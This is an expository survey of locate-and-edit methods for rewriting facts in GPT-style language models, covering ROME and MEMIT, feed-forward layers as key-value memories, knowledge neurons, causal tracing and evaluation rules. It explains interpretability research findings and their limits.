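# Locate-and-edit model editing of feed-forward layers in GPT-style language models

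## Editing a language model's weights: the basic terms

Locate-and-edit model editing, which some papers call "locate-then-edit", is a family of methods for changing particular facts in a trained language model. These methods first find the weights (the numbers that training sets) that mediate a fact, then rewrite them with a directly calculated update, without retraining the model. Most later work builds on two methods from 2022. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact at a time, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They meant it as a tool for finding out how GPT-style models store facts, not as a practical way to update those facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) then extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Model editing is appealing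 in practice because facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them takes far more computation than changing a few matrices.

### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a GPT-style model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

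Between the input and that prediction the model holds one vector for each token, the hidden state. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 of them; GPT-J, with six billion, has 28. These two models turn up in most of the early experiments. Each layer adds two vectors to the hidden state:

h = h_prev + a + m

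Here h_prev is the hidden state from the layer before, a is the output of attention, and m is the output of the feed-forward layer. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, and in these models it moves information only forwards, so a token's hidden state depends on that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward layer (often "MLP") processes each token position separately:

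m = W · σ(W_in · norm(h_prev + a))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. First, norm rescales its input, and the matrix W_in turns the result into a longer vector. Then σ applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and the matrix W, called the down-projection, brings the vector back to the length of the hidden state. Most locate-and-edit methods rewrite W, on the view that it acts as a memory that returns a stored value for a given key. The ROME paper writes this matrix as W_proj and the MEMIT paper as W_out. GPT-J computes attention and the feed-forward output in parallel, so its formula has norm(h_prev), without the term a, but the same editing methods apply.

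Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the starting vector plus every layer's a and m. A change to one layer's m therefore carries into the final hidden state, though it also changes what later layers add. The model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by an output matrix, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

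### One fact, followed through

Papers on model editing represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The standard example is (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Researchers use the triple as notation and don't expect to find it written out in the weights. They give the model a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and check which token it predicts next.

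Meng and colleagues propose that the model recalls the fact in three steps, and the evidence for this comes later. First, attention gathers the pieces of the name "Space Needle" into one hidden state at the end of the name. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack then add information about the subject at that position. Finally, attention in later layers copies this information to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the final hidden state gives "Seattle" a high probability. An edit request replaces the object with a new one, written o*, here Paris. If the edit works, the same prompt leads to "Paris".

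A "high probability" can be well below 50%. In the ROME experiments, the team collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and the first token of the correct object had an average probability of 27.0%. The rest of the probability goes to other continuations, many of which are also sensible English. For example, a sentence about where a building stands may continue with "downtown" or "the" before it names the city.

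### What the editor must be able to reach

Locate-and-edit methods need white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal activations. To find where to edit with ROME, the experimenter records the hidden states of a normal run, then overwrites single states in a second run and lets the computation continue from there. To write the fact, ROME reads the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject and uses gradients (the directions in which small changes to a vector would raise the probability of "Paris") to find what W should return for it. It also needs the key covariance, a statistic about ordinary text that Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 vectors that entered W as the model processed Wikipedia articles. Finally, it reads W and replaces it with an altered version.

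A text-only interface takes a prompt and returns text, without exposing any of these quantities. An interface that also returned token probabilities would reveal only the last step of the calculation. Neither lets users change the model's matrices, so outsiders can edit a model only if its developer has published the weights for download.

Recent work keeps to the first kind. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edits GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, all of which anyone can download from the Hugging Face model library. These models are small, and editing them requires only modest hardware. In LLaMA3-8B, the down-projection of one layer is a matrix of 14,336 by 4,096 numbers. It takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for the whole model at the same precision. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single workstation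 graphics card once the covariance is available.

### Other ways to change the answer

Several other techniques can get a model to answer "Paris", and editing papers use them as rivals.

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact and lets gradient descent settle the new weights, which, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) notes, often disturbs unrelated knowledge.
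- A learned editor, or hypernetwork, is a second network that its makers train in advance to turn the fine-tuning gradient for a new fact into a weight update.
- An external memory leaves the original weights alone and keeps the new facts in a separate store, which *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as holding plain text, hidden states, token embeddings or a knowledge graph.
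- Prompting, or in-context editing, puts a sentence stating the new fact in front of the user's question, and Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, point out that the length of the model's input limits how many facts fit.
- Activation steering changes hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights as they were; Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, do this to the attention outputs of a range of middle and late layers.

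Locate-and-edit methods overlap with fine-tuning. ROME and the fine-tuning baseline in its paper both change only the down-projection of one layer, and both use gradient descent. ROME, however, uses gradient descent to find a target vector, then solves an equation for the weights. Learned editors need hours or days of preparation, but then make each edit in about a tenth of a second.

### Efficacy, generalisation, specificity

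Getting one prompt to yield one new word is easy, so researchers score an edit in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the edited prompt yields the new object. Generalisation is the share of rephrasings, such as "Which city is the Space Needle in?", that also yield it. Specificity, which some papers call "locality", is the share of prompts about other subjects that keep their old answers. For example, the model should still place the Pike Place Market in Seattle. Papers often combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. Many also track fluency, usually by measuring repetition, because a damaged model may write the new object over and over.

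Two test sets supply most of the prompts. The older, zsRE (for "zero-shot relation extraction"), contains questions with true answers. A typical record asks what year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned and gives 1958 as the answer to write into the model. It adds a rephrased question and a randomly drawn unrelated one, here about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. The ROME evaluation used 10,000 such records. Because the answers are true, a model may produce some of them before any edit. The random question is a weak test of side effects, since an edit about a tank is unlikely to change the model's answer about a strike. In that evaluation, all seven editors scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on specificity, while the unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2%.

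Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder on both counts. Each of its 21,919 records has a false fact as its target, so that a successful edit cannot just bring out information already in the model. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Each record has two paraphrase prompts, some of which open with an irrelevant sentence as a distraction. The main innovation is the ten neighbourhood prompts in each record, which concern other subjects for which the old object is true, such as the Turkish Historical Society, the airline AnadoluJet and other organisations with headquarters in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because their hidden states are probably close to that of the edited subject, which makes them the most likely to be changed unintentionally by the edit.

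All three scores are necessary because a method can do well on two and badly on the third, as the results for the rival methods show. On 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, a hypernetwork that the team had trained on CounterFact reached 99.9% efficacy and 95.8% generalisation. Its specificity was only 6.9%, against 78.1% for the unedited model, so it had in effect learned to give the new object for neighbouring subjects too. The harmonic mean of its three scores was 18.1. Fine-tuning with a tight limit on how far each weight could move scored 99.1% on efficacy and 70.3% on specificity, but only 48.7% of the paraphrases followed the edit.

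### Two rules for counting a success

All of these percentages depend on what counts as "yielding" the new object, and the literature has two answers. Under the first rule, an edit succeeds if the new object is more likely than the old one after the prompt p:

P(o* | p) > P(o | p)

Under the second rule, the new object must be the model's top prediction. Suppose an edit replaces "Seattle" with "Paris", and the model then gives "Paris" a probability of 5%, "Seattle" 4% and "the" 30%. The edit passes the first rule but fails the second. For specificity, the first rule instead requires the old object to stay more probable than the new one. The original ROME and MEMIT evaluations applied the second rule to zsRE and the first to CounterFact, so the figures for the two test sets measure different things even within one paper.

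Pohl and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring the same edits under both rules. They edited GPT-J with 2,048 CounterFact records, in batches of 16 facts, and averaged the scores over all of each record's test prompts, including those where the answer should not change.

| Method (GPT-J, CounterFact) | New or old object, whichever is right, is the likelier of the two | Right object is the top prediction |
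|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 |
| Prompting, with retrieval of relevant facts | 0.800 | 0.365 |
| Prompting, with all facts in the batch | 0.794 | 0.391 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.688 | 0.356 |
| No edit | 0.614 | 0.095 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under the comparison rule and last under the top-prediction rule. An unedited model (bottom row) scores 0.614 under the comparison rule, presumably because it passes most of the tests that require no change, so 0.866 is a smaller gain than it looks. In the top-prediction column, Pohl and colleagues gave partial credit for objects longer than one token, so three correct tokens out of four count as 0.75.

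Both rules remain in use. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) keeps the original division between the two test sets. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) applies the top-prediction rule to all three CounterFact scores, on the ground that it is more rigorous, while *EAMET* (2025) uses it for efficacy and generalisation but keeps the comparison for specificity. Liu and colleagues also score by top prediction, and report 98.8% efficacy, 54.4% generalisation and 11.3% specificity on CounterFact after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. That specificity is far below the 70% and more that good editors get under the comparison rule, but it may be due as much to the prompts as to the edits, since the unedited GPT-J in the table above put the right object first only about a tenth of the time.

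## The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors already pointed out that a feed-forward layer works as a key-value memory, which takes in one vector (the key) and returns another (the value). Researchers use the phrase in two senses, and what an editor should change depends on which one is meant. In the per-neuron reading, a layer holds thousands of small memories, each made of one row of the first matrix and one column of W. In the linear associative memory reading, W as a whole stores many key-value pairs, and no column belongs to any one pair. ROME adopts the linear reading, though much of the early evidence about what feed-forward layers store comes from studies of single neurons.

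### One neuron, one memory

A neuron here is one entry of the long vector between the two matrices. Write x for the rescaled hidden state that enters the layer, r_i for row i of W_in and c_i for column i of W. If we leave out constant offsets, the layer's output splits into one term per neuron:

m = Σ_i a_i c_i, where a_i = σ(r_i · x)

The dot product r_i · x is large when the input points the same way as the row, so the row acts as a pattern detector. The neuron's activation a_i sets how much of column c_i goes into the output. This is only algebra and applies to any two-layer network, so it takes evidence to show that the rows respond to recognisable patterns and that the columns hold something useful about those patterns.

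Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the rows keys and the columns values. To look for patterns that activate the neurons, they randomly picked ten neurons from each layer of a language model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. For each of these 160 neurons, they cut off every training sentence after each possible word and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

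The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one neuron in the first layer responds to text that ends in "substitutes". Patterns in higher layers had more to do with meaning. A neuron in layer 13 responds to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responds to text about television shows. The method is limited because only one person annotated each neuron, and because the 25 strongest triggers give little information about what a moderate activation means.

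To find out what the columns contribute, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, as if it were a final hidden state, and noted which word scored highest. They compared this word with the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 upwards, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% that random guessing would give with this model's very large vocabulary. A few neurons have much higher match rates. One column in layer 15 ranks "part" first, and "part" followed 92% of that neuron's top 50 triggers, including one ending in "owing in large".

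However, a layer's output usually combines contributions from many neurons. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of the examples, the top-ranked word for the layer's summed output differed from the top-ranked word for every individual column.

### What the columns add to the prediction

Each column pushes on the probability of every word in the vocabulary, and the size of the push is easy to calculate. Let e_w be the row of the output matrix that scores word w. If neuron i adds a_i c_i to the hidden state h, and we ignore normalisation and everything that later layers do, then

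P(w) ∝ exp(e_w · h) · exp(a_i (e_w · c_i))

For a positive activation, the second factor is above one when e_w · c_i is positive, so the neuron makes w more likely, and below one when e_w · c_i is negative. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this to study whole lists of words rather than only the top word. They took the 30 words that a column raises most and asked annotators to find themes shared by at least four of the words. One column in GPT-2 raises "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

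This time the team also gave annotators random vectors with the same average and spread as the real columns. People can find a theme in almost any list, so the comparison is needed to interpret the results. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the words under real columns fitted a theme, against 22.7% under random vectors. In the smallest GPT-2, it was 37% against 16%. The columns therefore carry meaning, but about two fifths of the apparent meaning would also appear with random vectors. A layer's full output was harder to interpret than its columns. Once the annotators set aside common function words and punctuation, only 19.7% of the output's top words fitted a theme in the Wikipedia model, and 11.8% in GPT-2.

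The follow-up found that feed-forward layers promote words more than they veto them, whereas the earlier paper had suggested that the layers might work by vetoing the top-ranked word. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a feed-forward layer moved the eventual answer into first place, the largest increase in that word's score from any of the layer's ten most active neurons averaged 8.5, and the largest decrease averaged 4.9. Words that lost first place received increases and decreases of about equal size, so they mostly fell because other words overtook them. Geva and colleagues also used promotion to steer the model. When they fixed the activations of ten hand-picked neurons with harmless associations at a high value, the share of toxic completions on a set of provocative prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

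Interpretability researchers still use the per-neuron formula. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes neurons that respond to particular combinations of two numbers and whose columns encode the sum. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from the same formula.

### Knowledge neurons

A pattern such as "ends with a time range" is still some way from a fact about Dublin. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to close the gap by looking for the neurons behind individual facts. They worked with BERT, a model that reads the text on both sides of a blank and fills it in, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron they computed an attribution score:

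Attr_i = ā_i ∫₀¹ P′(α ā_i) dα

Here ā_i is the neuron's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is a, and P′ is the slope of that probability. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps and added up the slopes. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. From these, they kept only the neurons shared by a large proportion of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. This second filter is meant to remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar.

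On average, 4.13 neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers. The average is partly a result of the design, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter until it lay between two and five. The small overlap between the sets is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03% in relative terms, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect (falls of 1.47% and 1.27%). The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had selected the neurons for roughly the property it then measured. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, a neuron's attribution score is P(ā_i) − P(0), the loss of probability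 from switching off that one neuron. A test on new text from the web is stronger evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject.

Dai and colleagues also tried an early form of locate-and-edit. For each fact, they edited the columns of about four neurons, subtracting the vector for the old object and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new object became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never when they changed random neurons instead. This success rate is poor compared with ROME's later results, possibly because single neurons are the wrong unit. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared knowledge neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large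 learned dictionary. Removing such features from the hidden state after the feed-forward layer reduced the model's probability for the right answer about 1.9 times as much as removing knowledge neurons did. The gap is smaller for interpretability. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that people can make sense of feed-forward neurons nearly as well as sparse autoencoder features.

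### The whole matrix as one memory

In the linear associative memory interpretation, the entire vector of activations is the key k and the vector W k is the value v, so there is no need to find neurons specific to a fact. Meng and colleagues trace the idea to 1972 papers by Kohonen and Anderson. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied it to image generators. By changing one stored pair, they made a model that generates images of churches draw trees growing out of the towers.

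The simplest such memory adds up one matrix per pair, each the product of a value (as a column) and a key (as a row):

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by the key k_j returns each value v_i in proportion to the dot product k_i · k_j. If the keys all have length one and stand at right angles to one another, every dot product is zero except that of k_j with itself, and the memory returns exactly v_j. Otherwise the values leak into each other. Take two keys of length one and two values:

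k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1)

The dot product of the keys is 0.6. The simple sum gives a W with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying W by the first key gives (1, 0.6), which is v₁ plus 0.6 of v₂, and multiplying it by the second gives (0.6, 1). Editing papers call this leakage interference.

A better choice of W can remove the leakage here. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, and look for the W that makes the total squared error ‖V − WK‖² as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero, which gives

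(V − WK)Kᵀ = 0, so W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

If K Kᵀ has an inverse, multiplying by it on the right gives

W = V Kᵀ(K Kᵀ)⁻¹ = V K⁺

K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, which exists even when the inverse does not. The matrix K Kᵀ is the key covariance C, which measures how much the keys overlap. In the example, the solution has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and it returns both values exactly. Exact recall requires larger weights when the keys overlap more. Raising the dot product of the keys from 0.6 to 0.99 would raise the largest entry from 1.25 to about 7.

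Two key-value pairs fully determine this small matrix. A third key, such as (0.8, 0.6), is a combination of the first two, so the matrix already returns (0.35, 0.75) for it. If the third pair has a different value, least squares can only spread the error over all three pairs. A real down-projection can store far more pairs, but it must handle every token of every text, so its keys must overlap and any new pair that an editor inserts will disturb some of the old ones.

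Training minimises errors in next-token prediction, not the squared error above, so it is not guaranteed to produce a least-squares memory. The MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues presents the least-squares form as an assumption, introducing it with the word "suppose". For the algebra, this assumption is easy to satisfy. Given any matrix W and any set of keys, if the values are defined as whatever W returns for those keys, W fits the pairs with zero error. The substantive claim, that these pairs correspond to facts about subjects and that changing one pair changes one fact, can only be tested by experiment.

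The two readings describe the same multiplication. If only one neuron were active, the key would have one nonzero entry, W would return that neuron's column, and the readings would coincide. With hundreds of neurons active, the readings lead to different edits. Changing a column affects every input that activates its neuron, regardless of what the other neurons do. A change to W aimed at a particular key affects other inputs only to the extent that their keys overlap with it, and the editor can use C to reduce that effect further.

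### Not the keys and values of attention

Attention also has keys and values, but they are unrelated to those of the associative memory, as a footnote in the ROME paper points out. In attention, the model computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key from each token it can attend to. Softmax turns these comparisons into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' values. Dai and colleagues point out that the per-neuron formula has the same form, with x as the query and σ in place of softmax. But attention computes new keys and values for each prompt, whereas the rows and columns of a feed-forward layer stay the same until somebody changes the weights.

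| | Key | Value | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A vector computed from a token | A second vector computed from the same token | The current prompt |
| Feed-forward layer, per neuron | A row of W_in | A column of W | One pair of weight vectors per neuron |
| Feed-forward layer, linear memory | The vector that enters W | The vector that W returns | All of W jointly |

### How many pairs fit

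A memory that must return arbitrary values exactly can hold only as many pairs as its keys have entries. A language model can manage with less precision, because the right token only has to score higher than the others. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) gave every input and output a random unit vector with d entries and built W as the simple sum from the example above. The memory's answer is the output whose vector has the largest dot product with W k. They proved that a d-by-d matrix can then store a number of pairs that grows like d², up to logarithmic factors, provided each input has its own output. Allowing keys to overlap causes interference but makes this capacity possible, since a memory with keys at right angles can hold only d pairs.

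Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large d, and their rough argument shows why there is one. With n stored pairs, the right output scores about 1. Each wrong output gets a random score, from all the leakage, with a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2n log n)/d, and it reaches 1 when

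d² = 2n log n

If d² is larger than this by any fixed percentage, some matrix retrieves every pair with high probability, and if it is smaller by any fixed percentage, none does. For d = 1,000, the formula gives roughly 46,000 pairs, compared with 1,000 for exact recall.

Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for a feed-forward layer with m neurons, which can store about m times d pairs, again up to logarithmic factors. Small networks they trained followed the predicted growth. They also showed that a one-layer transformer can keep its facts in attention matrices instead. These results show how much such a memory could hold, not how much a trained language model does hold. Assuming random vectors is also favorable, since the keys for two towers in Seattle are probably more similar than two random vectors would be. For a linear memory, requiring each input to have its own output is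 a serious restriction, because many landmarks are in Paris, and the guaranteed capacity can drop back to d when outputs repeat.

### Patterns of expression or knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that feed-forward weights store patterns, which they call "token expression patterns", but deny that these amount to knowledge. They applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to sentences in which BERT must choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The method identified the plural neuron in every plural word pair they tested. Switching it off also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, as one would expect of a neuron for grammatical number. But it did the same to "scattered", which tends to appear with plural nouns but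 can also describe a singular one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Switching off these neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed the answer, flipping at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and test set.

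ROME does far better on the edited prompt itself, with success rates above 96% in Niu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, so they also tested the edits with different wordings. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada and Rome as the capital of Italy when the city came first in the sentence. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Someone who believed that Rome was Canada's capital would agree to both wordings, and Niu and colleagues take such consistency to be part of what knowledge means.

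This is a good argument against calling what the layer stores "knowledge", but a weaker one against describing the layer as a key-value memory. A linear associative memory works in one direction. It maps a key for Canada to a value that includes the capital, but nothing in W K ≈ V stores the reverse mapping from the capital to the country, so the key-value account predicts the failure of symmetry. The grammar result shows that the same machinery handles both grammar and facts, not that facts are stored elsewhere, which fits Geva and colleagues' original findings. The synonym failures are harder to reconcile with the key-value account, because a memory of facts about toothache should have similar keys for both names of the condition.

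Other papers have revised the thesis instead of rejecting it. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found facts that no fixed set of neurons accounts for, and proposes that neurons correspond to queries, with attention selecting among them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons route information. It repeated the attribution for 20 prompts at a single layer, and the same eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points, whereas it should have fallen if those neurons stored the answer. The sample is small, and Dai and colleagues selected neurons much more strictly, keeping only about four per fact. *Darkness Visible* concludes that the facts reach this layer through attention. The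 three-step account of Meng and colleagues also has attention carrying the fact to the end of the prompt, so the finding is stronger evidence against storage in these particular neurons than against storage in other feed-forward layers.

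## Locating a fact, and whether the location is the best place to edit

GPT-2 XL has 48 down-projections, and an editor could treat any of them as a linear memory. To rewrite a fact, the editor has to choose one of them and the token at which to read the key. Meng and colleagues made both choices for ROME with causal tracing, an experiment in which they corrupted the subject of a prompt and then restored one hidden state at a time to see which restorations brought back the right answer. Editing at the location that tracing identifies makes sense if three claims hold, each with weaker evidence than the one before: restoring a state recovers the fact, the weights that produce this state store the fact, and those weights are the best ones to change.

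### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing puts one prompt through the model three times, for example "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that encode the subject's tokens, before they enter the first layer. The model still receives "is in the city of", but has lost most of the information about what is there.
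3. In the restored run, the subject stays corrupted, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts the saved clean state back. All later steps continue from this mixture of noisy and clean states.

The total effect is the damage that the noise does to the probability of the right object o. The indirect effect of a state is the part of that damage that restoring the state repairs:

TE = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

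IE = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced this prompt in GPT-J. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399. The states' indirect effects do not add up to the total effect, because restoring one state also changes the states computed from it, so the effects overlap.

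Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the token vectors, and repeated each prompt with ten different draws. With a third of that noise, the model still mostly gave the right answer, so there was too little damage to detect any repair.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

For the 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered much of the lost probability at two sites. One is the last token of the prompt, in the last layers, which was expected because restoring the final layer's state there necessarily restores the prediction completely.

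The other site, at the last token of the subject, was the new finding. Restoring the state there at layer 15 (counting from 0) had an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the total effect. This state cannot depend on any word after the subject, so when a prompt opens with "The Space Needle", the model has assembled useful information about the building before it processes the words that show the answer should be a city. The most effective layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues selected it separately for each statement, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, an indirect effect of about 11 percentage points.

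Because a hidden state contains the outputs of both attention and feed-forward layers, Meng and colleagues next restored these outputs separately. Restoring the output of one layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect of the feed-forward outputs peaked at 6.6 percentage points, for a window centred on layer 17, while attention reached only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, with a peak around layer 32. ROME edits only one feed-forward layer, although the evidence for choosing these layers comes from restoring ten together.

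Some facts also differ from the average pattern. The decisive token is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". The model's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mostly on the word "Madame". In one prompt about a musician, no feed-forward outputs inside the name had much effect, and the model apparently predicted "piano" from the word "performing". A correct answer of that kind may not involve any stored fact about the subject.

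### How much depends on the noise

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with other noise distributions, and when they also added noise to the token after the subject. But all these checks used random noise, which produces vectors that no real text would. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the subject for another real one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" might become "The Colosseum is in". They selected 145 pairs of prompts from the data of Meng and colleagues and restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, usually five layers at a time.

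The familiar peak around layer 16 appeared with noise but was barely visible when the subjects were swapped instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise, and the difference persisted when effects were measured by the gap between the scores of the two candidate answers instead of by probability. Restoring a window of several layers jointly also gives a sharper peak than restoring them one by one and adding up the effects.

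Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from another task, in which a small GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head (a unit that computes part of a layer's attention output) normally helps by signalling that "John" has appeared twice. When they added noise to the second "John", this signal largely disappeared, and the head appeared harmful in their measurements. They therefore recommend swapping subjects, but they do not dismiss the results obtained with noise. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping even gave the sharper peak.

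The gap may have a less troubling cause. After the swap from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, the subject is still a famous monument in a European capital, so the measured effect of restoring a state reflects only the information that distinguishes the two. Noise destroys the general information too, so the measured effect then includes recovering it. In either case, the claim that restoring a state recovers the fact still holds, but the concentration in a few middle layers is partly a product of the method. The comparison provides less evidence about which token matters, because Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs only at the last token of the subject.

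### From carrying a fact to storing it

Restoring a state can recover the answer even if the state doesn't contain it. For example, if the subject is a single token, restoring its vector before the first layer removes all the noise, so the answer returns in full. But that vector may only identify the word, and the model could still look up everything else in later layers. Restoration shows that a state carries enough information for the rest of the model to produce the answer, but not how much computation remains.

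Meng and colleagues designed a further test to separate these cases. They again restored a hidden state at the subject, but froze the outputs of the feed-forward layers at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so the restored state could not act through those layers. If the state already contains the fact, freezing them should hardly matter, because attention can still carry the fact to the end of the prompt. If the state only identifies the subject, the model cannot look up the fact in those layers, and restoring the state should have no effect.

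With feed-forward outputs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition. This is better evidence of a lookup than the plain traces, since it suggests that the feed-forward layers between these two groups turn a subject's identity into facts about it. However, the frozen outputs come from a noisy run, so they may add misleading information as well as withhold correct information.

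These results are the basis for the three-step account of recall described earlier. Its core is Meng and colleagues' localised factual association hypothesis, which says that the model recalls facts in a middle range of feed-forward layers as it processes the last token of the subject. They also conjecture that any layer in this range could store a given fact equally well.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the same process without noise. They took about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J, and prevented the last token from attending to selected earlier tokens across a window of layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers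 lowered it by 35% to 45%. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

To find out what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They counted how many of the 50 appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, the share rose from layer to layer and came close to 50%. It was far lower at the other positions they checked. To find the source of these words, they set the attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero, then did the same with the feed-forward outputs. The early feed-forward layers contributed most.

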